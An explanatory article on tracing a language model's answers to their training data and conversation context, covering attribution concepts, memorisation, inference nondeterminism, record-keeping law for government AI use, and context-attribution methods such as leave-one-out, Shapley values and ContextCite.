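# Tracing a language model's answer to its training data and its conversation

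## What it means to trace an answer, and why it is hard

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Tracing an answer means finding out where its content came from. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) describes two sources, the text on which a developer trained the model and the text the model receives when someone asks it something. Most answers draw on both, and nothing in the finished text shows which part came from which source. Wührl and colleagues call the task "still largely unsolved".

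### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is often one token, a rare word several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate procedure then picks one token. It may always take the most probable, or it may draw at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can bring different answers on different runs. The chosen token joins the sequence and the computation starts again. The probability of a whole answer of T tokens is therefore a product (the upright bar means "given"):

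P(answer) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × … × P(token T | context, tokens 1 to T−1)

No step in this loop notes down a source.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the developer runs the model over text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining uses large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Post-training then uses example instructions with good replies, pairs of better and worse replies, and exercises whose results a program can check. All of this text is the training data.

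The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which gives a sense of scale. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training data, less than one per cent of the pretraining amount.

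Once training ends, the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users' questions do not change them. What a user adds goes into the context, which is everything the model is given when it answers, including the question, earlier turns, uploaded files, documents fetched by a search, and results from tools. The context usually also includes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or the organisation places before the conversation and the user seldom sees.

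*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts all these factors into one expression, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ), where y is the answer, x the user's prompt, E any external material in the context, M the model, T the training data and θ the weights. Training data affects an answer only through the weights it helped to set, so a developer could delete every training document after training without changing the model's replies. The context, however, is present when the model answers, so an investigator can change it and see whether the answer changes.

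### Support, influence and record

Take an invented case. A town's benefits office gives its caseworkers an assistant built on a commercial model. A caseworker uploads the office's housing-support policy and asks what to tell a woman whose claim the office refused on 3 March. The assistant's answer contains three statements:

- She has 21 days from the date of the decision to ask for a review.
- Housing support is means-tested, so her savings count as well as her income.
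- Most reviews take about ten working days.

The 21-day figure comes from the uploaded policy. The policy doesn't mention means-testing; the model learned that part of its answer in training, from many texts about welfare. No document in the context or the training data gives the figure of ten working days for this office or any other, and the model produced the sort of number that tends to end such a sentence. All three statements sound equally sure. The caseworker doesn't know where each one came from, and tracing is the attempt to find out.

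Asking where an answer came from can mean asking which documents support it or which documents influenced it. A document supports an answer if a reader would find the same claim in it, whether or not the model used it. A document influenced an answer if the answer would have been different, or less likely, without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls support "corroborative" and influence "contributive". Its running example is the diameter of the moon, 3,475 kilometres. A fact sheet with that figure supports the answer whichever model gave it, even if the sheet was not in the model's training data. Whether the sheet influenced the answer depends on the particular model that gave it.

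Support and influence can each occur without the other. *ContextCite* (2024), which introduces a method for scoring the parts of a context, describes a model that misinterprets a fact in its context and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, while a search for influence leads to the misread passage, which a person needs in order to correct the error. Conversely, a web page published last week that gives ten working days for reviews at the benefits office would support the third statement but could not have influenced it. *DataDignity* (2026) cautions that a high place in its own rankings of likely source documents is evidence of support and "not a definitive causal claim".

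The third question is what the logs record as input to the model. A log can show that the policy file was in the context, which version it was, and what system prompt was used, but not whether the file made any difference to the answer. If the file was never in the context, it cannot have influenced the answer by that route. Being able to rule this out may already be very useful to a caseworker facing a complaint.

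An obvious shortcut is to ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving four open models a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, then asking whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" whether the document was about France or Canada, but they reported the document as the source when it was about France and their own knowledge when it was about Canada.

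The researchers then edited the models' cache, the intermediate results a model keeps for each token it has processed. Removing or swapping the document after the answer never changed the report. Copying in the cached question and answer from another run, where the words were identical but the document was different, reversed the report in every case they counted. So the report depends on a trace left by answering. But Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs that had started with the expected answer and report, and they did not establish how accurate such reports are in general. They also could not tell whether the trace reflects support, meaning that a supporting document was available, or influence, meaning that the model used it.

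### Why the origin is hard to recover

During training, each document slightly changes billions of a model's weights, and the next document changes the same weights again. As Lemley and Cooper explain, one generally cannot point to the part of a model that holds a particular document, the way one can point to the ones and zeros that make up a text file. Even the companies that train the models cannot do this.

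A model's weights also have little room to store text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 would hold about 25 billion bits, or one bit for every 235 tokens of its pretraining text. The estimate comes from models of at most 1.5 billion weights, and Lemley and Cooper warn against treating it as a general law. But even if the true capacity is ten times higher, the model cannot store most of the text word for word.

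The second statement in the benefits answer is hard to trace for a different reason. Thousands of documents explain means-testing, so removing any one of them and retraining the model would not change the answer. By the definition above, each document has almost no influence on its own, although together they account for the whole statement.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well different methods find the responsible documents when many documents teach the same fact. They trained a small model further on made-up facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each one. A method called TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when a single document taught each fact, but fewer than 10 per cent when fifty did. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Keyword search held up well, but the made-up facts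 contained distinctive names that it could match, and "means-tested" is not a distinctive name. Image generators show a related effect called attribution decay. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author*, it is an open question whether language models show it too.

Models also recombine phrases from their training text. Many texts contain "reviews", "most" and "ten working days", but none has to contain the sentence the assistant wrote. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for outputs that have nothing similar in meaning anywhere in the pretraining text. This is a useful test for statements like the third one, but finding no similar text doesn't prove that the model made the statement up. If the assistant had worked out that the woman's deadline was 24 March, it would have been correct, even though no document would have contained that answer.

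Training and context can both contribute to a single token. When the model produces "21", the figure comes from the policy, but the model's tendency to put a number of days there comes from training. If the office had put its policy on the web years ago, the figure might be in the weights too. In that case, an investigator who removes the file and still sees "21" learns little, because the file may have been irrelevant or the model may have already learned its content.

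Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this overlap with four methods that score passages in the context. They mixed passages used in extra training of the model with passages that were not, and found that the scores did not distinguish between the two. On one model, Llama 3 8B, they also compared each method's ranking of passages before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

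The training data and the conversation sometimes disagree. For example, most offices might allow a month for reviews while this one allows 21 days. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) found that changing the authority a prompt claims for a piece of context, without changing its content, shifts which source the model follows. A heading such as "official policy" or "old draft" could therefore affect whether the model answers a month or 21 days. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals for answers from context and answers from training become easier to separate in the later stages of the model's computation. This offers some hope for tracing answers, although a removal test cannot detect those signals.

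The user cannot see part of the context, such as the system prompt. A service may also rewrite the question before the model receives it or filter the reply afterwards. Hohensinner and colleagues call such processing a grey zone, because a given system may or may not have it. If the assistant's supplier had added an instruction to reassure claimants that reviews are quick, that instruction would explain the figure of ten working days, but the caseworker could not have found it on the screen.

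Last, the training data is usually unpublished. Wührl and colleagues note that commercial services do not disclose it beyond what disclosure laws may require. Much of the evidence on tracing answers to training documents therefore comes from open models such as Olmo 3, or from small models that researchers trained for the purpose. It is an assumption, often a large one, that these findings also hold for the model behind a commercial assistant.

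### Memorisation, where the wording survives

Memorised passages are an exception to most of this. A model has memorised a passage when training has made that exact sequence of tokens unusually probable, far more so than any alternative. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die. In their earlier work with colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from just a short snippet of the book's opening.

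The same procedure failed with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model wrote a different, plausible novel instead. A text can therefore be in the training data without being recoverable. The model may also have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails, since another prompt might succeed. Published estimates put the share of training sequences that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent, but Lemley and Cooper stress that these are averages tied to particular models and procedures.

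For everyday tracing, it matters more how often a model repeats memorised text without being asked to. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked the output of three open models against their complete training text and counted verbatim stretches of at least 50 tokens.

| What the model received | Outputs with a verbatim stretch of 50 tokens or more |
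|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences close to the training material | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The high figure in the last row comes mostly from duplicated boilerplate such as code and coding exercises. None of the three models was a finished chatbot, and Barmina and colleagues caution that post-training may raise or lower the rates. Still, an investigator should expect that most answers' wording won't appear intact in the training data. When it does, Worledge and colleagues sensibly suggest calling the output memorised only if the source matches it exactly and also strongly influenced it. Even then, the investigator may be able to identify the passage but not a particular source for it, because in the Olmo 3 data the opening of a typical long match occurred between 18 and 71 times.

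### The order of work

The methods differ widely in how much effort they take and how reliable their results are, so it makes sense to start with the easiest and most reliable. For the benefits answer, the first step is to save the record before anyone updates the model or deletes the conversation. The next is to remove the policy from the context, ask again, and check whether the new answer still includes the 21 days. Reading any sources the answer cites shows whether they support it, but not whether they influenced it.

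The next step is to search the training data for matching text. This shows definitively whether the wording appears there, but a match does not prove that the text influenced the answer. Estimating influence takes far more computing and gives approximations that need testing. Looking inside the model comes last because it takes specialist labour and its results are the hardest to interpret.

How far down this list an investigator can get depends mostly on their access to the model and its training data. An office that rents a commercial model can save its own records, vary the conversation and check citations. If the model's weights are public, it can also examine the model's internals. Searching the training text or estimating the influence of particular documents also requires the training data, which only the developer has for most models now in use.

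## Saving a record that can be traced later

The caseworker's screen shows a question, the name of an uploaded file and an answer containing three confidently worded statements. The model received more than this, and some of it may soon be gone. The office may replace the policy with a new version, and the supplier may rewrite the system prompt or retire the model. Every later step in tracing the answer depends on what someone saved before these changes.

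### What a usable record holds

Jones Walker, a US law firm, warns organisations that they may have to reconstruct how AI contributed to a decision. Its list covers the system and version, the information that went in, the output, the controls, the reviewer and the action that followed. Tracing an answer to its sources takes the same items in finer detail. For the benefits answer, a complete entry might look like this:

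| Item | What the entry holds |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 March 2026, 10:42 |
| Model | The supplier's model, exact version dated 15 January 2026 |
| System prompt | Full text: "You help caseworkers at the benefits office. Use uploaded documents where they apply. Write plainly and politely." |
| Stored memory | One note from an earlier session: "Prefers short answers that fit into a letter." |
| Earlier turns | One request for a polite opening line, with the reply, both in full |
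| Files | Housing-support policy, version 7: the file itself and the text the software extracted from it |
| Retrieved passages | None (search switched off) |
| Tool calls | None |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, no seed |
| Question | What to tell a woman whose housing-support claim the office refused on 3 March, word for word |
| Output | All three statements, word for word |
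| Human edits | The caseworker changed "about ten working days" to "about two weeks" and sent the letter at 11:05 |

A record is clearer if it says "none" when the assistant ran no search, because a blank could also mean that the assistant ran a search and nobody recorded it.

Without the system prompt, an investigator could not tell whether the supplier had told the assistant to reassure claimants that reviews are quick. This entry shows that the supplier had not, which rules out one explanation for the ten working days. Some chat services also keep notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If a note from another case had given ten working days as the current review time, the figure would have come from the context, but an investigator without the note would look for it in the training data. The caseworker might also have typed the figure in an earlier turn.

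The record needs a copy of each file as well as its name, because the contents may change. Suppose that in April the office changes the deadline to 28 days and saves the new policy under the old name. Anyone who checks the answer in May will find that it contradicts the policy and will wrongly blame the model. The record also needs the text the model received, because software that converts a PDF may drop a table or a footnote, and some assistants pass on only the parts of a file that a search selects. An office can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which will almost certainly differ if even one character changes. The office can use the hash to check that a copy is the right one, but can't recover a lost file from it.

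Passages the assistant fetched by search should be saved for the same reason, since web pages change and the same search may return different pages next month. The record of a tool call should include both the request and the result. If the assistant had looked up the date of the refusal in the case system and received 13 March instead of 3 March, any deadline it calculated from that date would have been ten days late because of an error in the database.

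Many services offer a general model name that always points to the latest version. If a log records only that name, an investigator can't tell which model to test. The time of the request helps, because the investigator can compare it with the supplier's list of updates and the policy in force that day. Sampling settings show how much chance affected the choice of words.

Finally, the record needs both the model's output and the text that the office sent. The woman's letter says "about two weeks". Without the original output, an investigator could spend days looking for the source of a phrase that the caseworker wrote.

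Drafts and failed attempts belong in the record as well. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren’t ‘Thinking’*, describe a US case in which one side planned to use an investigation it had carried out with AI as evidence. The court ordered that side to hand over all the prompts and outputs, including unsuccessful ones, reasoning that if it was "supplying the numerator", its opponent could ask for the denominator. Similarly, if a caseworker asks five times and keeps the most convenient answer, the record should include all five attempts.

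### Why asking again is no substitute

An office that saved only the question might hope to recover the answer by asking it again. Chance is the first obstacle. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the service turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature. For a token i with score z(i), at temperature T:

P(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j

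Suppose the model gives "ten" a probability of 60 per cent and "fifteen" 40 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "ten" approaches 100 per cent. By convention, temperature zero means always choosing the most probable token. The top-p setting in the entry limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent.

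A computer makes these draws with a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the service lets users set the seed, saving and reusing it removes this source of variation. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed does not prevent numerical differences between runs.

The second obstacle is that the model or its context may have changed. A supplier can replace a model without changing its name. When a conversation grows too long, a service may drop the early turns or replace them with a summary, so the model no longer receives everything the user can still see. Pasting the whole visible conversation into a new chat may therefore give the model more text than it had the first time, and the stored memories it receives will probably be different too.

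The same model may give different answers to the same context, even at a temperature of zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. Computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition may involve rounding, the order of the additions can change the total. The lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all close to zero.

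Thinking Machines Lab showed that the calculations that produce a model's next-token probabilities do not depend on which of a graphics processor's (GPU's) many cores finishes first. Repeating the same large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed GPUs for the variation between runs because adding up the cores' results in whatever order they finished would change the rounding, but this was not the main cause.

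A server processes requests from different users together in a batch, whose size varies with how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core has enough work to do a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and add the subtotals. This changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding. Other users' requests can therefore change the wording of the caseworker's answer, even though the model doesn't use their text to produce it.

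The lab tested this by sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a commentary on the experiment, the model was Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights, and all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote three kinds of calculation so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

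With the fix, a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that its version, built into a widely used program for running models, cut the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a third design, LLM-42, which enforces identical results only for the requests that need them, so the slowdown depends on how many requests do. That might suit a public body that wants repeatable answers for official letters but not for every query. Only the operator of the servers can install these fixes, so an office that rents a model has to ask its supplier.

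A test of one prompt on one model cannot show how often answers vary elsewhere, but other studies have also found variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of hardware and batch settings and found that the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU version could all change the answers. Answers varied more in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, because a small early difference can change the steps that follow. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also identifies driver and software updates as causes. An exact rerun therefore needs the same hardware and software as well as the same model.

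Some parts of an answer are more stable than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities shift between runs and found almost no effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The large shifts were in tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. In the benefits answer, "21" probably had a probability near 1, since the policy was in the context, and should stay the same in most reruns. "Ten" may have been one of several plausible numbers, so a rerun that gives "fifteen" is not evidence that the caseworker misreported the first answer. Some services can return each token's probability along with the text. An office that can save these probabilities should, because they show which words could easily have been different.

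### What US federal agencies must keep

The law may require an office to keep much less than an investigator would want. In the United States, the Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions and procedures. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (memorandum, 21 August 2026) starts from the principle that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record.

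The Act's definition has two parts. First, an agency must have made or received the information in the course of public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the agency did or because the information itself is valuable. The National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they used the material officially, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, brought it into their own systems, controlled it, or need it for business or legal reasons. Applied to chatbots, this gives roughly the following:

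| Material | Probably a federal record | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used officially for more than personal convenience | Early queries that the employee neither circulates nor uses |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Results that the agency never acts on |
| Audit trails (logs of queries and results) | Captured by the agency and used, for example in an investigation | Kept by an employee only as a memory aid |

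How the memorandum treats text on a vendor's servers matters most for tracing. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, but it has once it both captures the text in an agency system, for example by downloading it, and uses it for official purposes. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at that digital-rights group, questioned whether an agency could even search records in a vendor's storage when a member of the public asks for them.

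An audit trail can become a federal record because of how it is used, even if its text stays the same. In one of the memorandum's examples, an employee switches on the audit trail while exploring topics for a white paper, then changes the subject and never uses the results. Her log is probably a personal file, which she may delete. In another example, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. That log is not a federal record merely because the agency keeps it, but if the security department extracts one employee's entries to investigate possible misuse, the extract becomes a federal record.

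If the benefits office were a federal agency, its letter to the claimant would be a record. The prompt used to generate the letter would probably be one too if it were saved in the case file, since the caseworker used it for official business. But if the prompt were left in the supplier's chat history, it would not fit the memorandum's description of a prompt that is likely to be a record, even though it shaped what the office told the claimant.

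Agencies may also destroy some records quickly. They can delete a "transitory" record, one they need for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, once it has served its purpose. They can delete an "intermediary" record, one they used to create a later record, once the later one exists. A prompt that produced a draft letter could well be an intermediary record, in which case the agency could keep the letter and lawfully delete the evidence of how it was written.

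### The argument over the Archives' approach

In *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, an article in the online journal Just Security, Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) criticize the narrow circumstances in which prompts count as records. They argue that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Marcum (2026) objected on social media that prompts count as records only if agencies keep them on their own systems, and that the public seemed to have had no chance to comment on the policy.

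These critics have a good case, given the memorandum's wording. If saving a prompt helps make it a record, an agency can have fewer records by saving less. The phrase "appropriate for preservation" is a partial safeguard, because it covers material that an agency ought to keep even if it has no policy of keeping it. But each agency decides what that includes, and outsiders can hardly challenge a decision about a prompt they don't know existed.

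The Archives also has a reasonable case. The law has never required officials to keep every rough note, and the memorandum treats an unused chatbot query much like one. The amount of material is very large. FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* reports more than 3.4 million AI users across the federal government in May 2026. Qflow's *NARA's AI Records Guidance (AC 11.2026)*, a software vendor's blog post, accepts that agencies have escaped the "nightmare scenario" of keeping ten million chatbot conversations, but cautions that the guidance leaves staff to judge which conversations count.

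That judgement is the weak point for anyone who wants to trace an answer. Letting staff delete queries they never used does little harm. But when the caseworker sends a letter, nobody knows whether the claimant will complain, and by the time she does, the chat may be gone. A better rule would be to save the full entry automatically whenever AI text goes into an official document or decision. The memorandum doesn't prevent an agency from doing this. It gives the example that an agency may require staff who use AI to search for records to keep their prompts in the case file, so that they can explain the search later if they have to.

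Some state and local bodies already define public records more broadly. King County, in Washington State, treats both prompts and results as public records if they relate to county business. Under the Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management*, employees create public records when they are doing their jobs, even if they use a personal account. Under a rule like Indiana's, a work conversation is a public record even if it is left with the vendor.

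### What the Washington State requests produced

Reporters from two public broadcasters, KNKX and Cascade PBS, filed public-records requests with nearly a dozen Washington State cities for two years of ChatGPT conversations that nobody had planned to publish. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes the thousands of pages they received, focusing on Bellingham and Everett because those cities replied fastest and most fully.

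The logs let the reporters compare what the chatbot wrote with what the cities sent. An assistant to Bellingham's mayor gave ChatGPT a state agency's call for grant applications and asked for a letter supporting the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half the sentences in the final letter matched the output fully or partly. In Everett, a three-sentence prompt produced the mayor's entire letter urging a member of Congress to support a bill on police drones. But video of a speech by the mayor showed that it was only vaguely similar to the version ChatGPT had written for staff. A log of outputs alone would not have shown that the two letters and the speech used different amounts of ChatGPT's text.

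Such comparisons are easy to overstate. Steve Zansberg, a media lawyer, writes in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) that half of the Bellingham letter was copied "verbatim". Sanford, however, reported full or partial matches and noted that the letter was not a word-for-word copy. Anyone with the log and the letter can check which description is correct.

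The logs also preserved errors that staff caught. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a state law that does not exist. When asked to summarise public comments on Everett's development plan, it reported "significant concerns" about rapid growth in 29 comments that seemed to the employee checking them to support more housing. Everett's council later approved plan updates containing long passages of ChatGPT's text. Sanford found no apparent factual errors in the published version, which would not have shown how much correction the text had needed.

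None of the documents the reporters reviewed had a label saying AI had helped write it, although Everett had told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for public policy decisions. Without the logs, readers would have had no reliable way to know whether AI had been used.

The requests returned no conversations by elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used both ChatGPT and Claude, but said she had not been logged in, so the services had not saved her chats. Lund described the work as "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. At the end of several logs, the employees ask ChatGPT how to export their chat history. Much of the record seems to have survived only because it happened to be saved in individual accounts.

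Other requesters have received less. Zansberg reports that the Texas Department of Transportation released chats, but the federal housing department refused to release the prompts and replies behind some of its policies, citing an exemption for internal deliberations. Colorado Springs refused to release its mayor's chats on similar grounds. By September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether public-records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are asking for records of the president's chatbot use.

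### Logging under the EU AI Act

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the European Union's AI Act with this year's changes marked. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically for as long as they are in use. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and check how it operates. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

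These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reason: technical standards and national oversight arrangements were running late, which made compliance harder than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out the new dates:

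| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, including employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also has a grace period for some systems already on the market when the duties begin. An assistant that assessed who qualifies for housing support would probably count as high-risk. One that only helped caseworkers word their letters might not, in which case Article 12 would not require it to keep a log.

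Even for a high-risk system, Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but does not list system prompts, retrieved passages or human edits. A supplier might comply by logging when the assistant ran and whether it failed, but not what it read. Six months is also short for a dispute that goes from a complaint to an internal review and then to court, and a claimant's right to an explanation is less useful once the log is gone. Jones Walker warns that a vendor's terms may leave a customer unable to retrieve prompts, outputs or logs. An office that rents its assistant should therefore specify in the contract which items the supplier will save, for how long, and how the office can retrieve them.

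## Finding which part of the conversation shaped the answer

An investigator who has the full saved entry can rebuild what the model received on 5 March, remove part of it and see whether the answer changes. The crudest test is to delete the policy file and ask again. But a single new answer depends partly on chance, and deleting the whole file can't show which sentence in it mattered. Context attribution, a task that *ContextCite* defined in 2024, scores each part of the context for its influence on a particular statement in the answer.

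### From removing text to a score

The investigator first splits the context into units, which can be sentences, paragraphs, documents or turns of the conversation, and picks a statement from the answer to explain, such as "She has 21 days from the date of the decision to ask for a review." The investigator then runs the model with some of the units missing, supplying the saved answer rather than having the model write a new one. This gives the probability the model assigns to each token in the statement, and the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities is the statement's log-probability.

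A log-probability of -2.0 corresponds to a probability of 13.5 per cent, and -8.0 to about 0.03 per cent. A fall of 0.7 roughly halves the probability. Because the answer's wording stays fixed, random sampling doesn't affect the measurement, and the investigator can detect changes too small to show up in a new answer.

The simplest scoring rule, leave-one-out, removes each unit in turn and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability falls. A context of 100 sentences needs 101 runs of the model, one with each sentence removed and one with the full context.

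Removing a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie. Official policies use many phrases like "in such cases", which depend on earlier sentences, so it is often safer to remove whole paragraphs than single sentences.

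### Two sentences that say the same thing

Suppose the housing-support policy gives the 21-day limit in its main text (sentence A) and repeats it in a summary box (sentence B). Sentence C says that claimants must ask for a review in writing. The model gives the 21-day statement these log-probabilities:

| Sentences in the context | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | -2.0 |
| B and C | -2.1 |
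| A and C | -2.1 |
| A and B | -2.5 |
| A alone, or B alone | -2.6 |
| C alone | -8.0 |
| None | -8.5 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of 0.1 each and C, the sentence about writing, a score of 0.5, so it ranks C first. But removing A and B together lowers the log-probability by 6.0. When only one of them is removed, the other makes up for the loss, so leave-one-out doesn't measure their combined effect.

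Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with the problem by considering every combination. Imagine adding the sentences to an empty context one at a time and noting how much the log-probability rises as each one arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [v(sentences before i, plus i) - v(sentences before i)]

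Here v is the log-probability with only those sentences present. Three sentences have six possible orders. In three of them, A comes before B and raises the log-probability by 5.9. In the other three, B has already supplied the deadline, so A adds only 0.1. A's average is therefore 3.0, and so is B's. C adds 0.5 in every order. Shapley values always add up to the full difference between an empty context and a complete one, which here is 6.5.

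The drawback is the amount of computation, since three sentences have eight combinations but 20 have more than a million. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders, though sampling 20 orders of 100 sentences still takes about 2,000 runs.

### Cheaper estimates

*ContextCite* removes sentences at random, keeping each with a probability of one half, and records how likely the statement is each time. It then fits a linear model to the results:

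predicted score = b + w(1) × k(1) + w(2) × k(2) + … + w(n) × k(n)

Each k is 1 if the sentence was present and 0 if it was not, and each weight w becomes that sentence's attribution score. The equation predicts log(p / (1 - p)), where p is the statement's probability, because a straight line fits this better than it fits p, which cannot go above 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it allows the method to work with few runs. One of the paper's examples uses 32 runs for 98 sentences.

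Fitting a line to the log-probabilities of all eight combinations above, without the LASSO penalty, also gives A and B 3.0 each and C 0.5. But the line predicts that removing A alone will lower the log-probability by 3.0, when the true figure is 0.1. *ContextCite* acknowledges that its linear assumption may fail when several sources repeat the same information. It suggests leaving a few random removals out of the fit and using them to check the predictions.

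Two other approaches leave the context intact. Gradient methods calculate how quickly the statement's log-probability would change if the numbers representing each context token changed slightly. Attention methods use the weights the model uses to combine information from earlier tokens, averaged over all its layers. Both approaches take little compute but are less dependable. In *ContextCite*'s tests, attention came close to the linear method on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, another open model.

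*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exact Shapley values for individual words and numbers. It replaces the language model with a much simpler predictor, which finds places in the context that resemble the current point in the answer and looks up which token came next. The values are exact for this predictor but only approximate for the model that wrote the answer.

| Method | Model runs for 100 sentences | Main weakness |
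|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | Misses repeated information |
| Linear model (ContextCite) | 32 or more | Assumes that effects add up |
| Shapley values, 20 sampled orders | About 2,000 | Cost |
| Gradients | One, plus a pass backwards through the model | Noisy in long contexts |
| Attention weights | One | Reliability varies between models |

### Testing the scores

One of the two usual ways to judge attribution scores is the top-k drop, which removes the k highest-scoring units together and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. A larger fall means the method found units that matter more to the answer.

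Which ranking does better depends on k, the number of top-ranked units removed. In the three-sentence example with k at 1, removing leave-one-out's top choice, C, lowers the log-probability by 0.5, while removing the top Shapley choice, A or B, lowers it by only 0.1. No ranking can do better than leave-one-out when k is 1, because it ranks units by exactly this drop. With k at 2, the Shapley ranking removes both A and B, which lowers the log-probability by 6.0, while leave-one-out removes C and either A or B, which lowers it by only 0.6.

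The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores can predict removals in general. The tester draws many random subsets of the context, adds up the scores of the units in each, and compares these totals with the statement's actual probabilities:

LDS = rank correlation between (sum of scores in each subset) and (actual probability with that subset)

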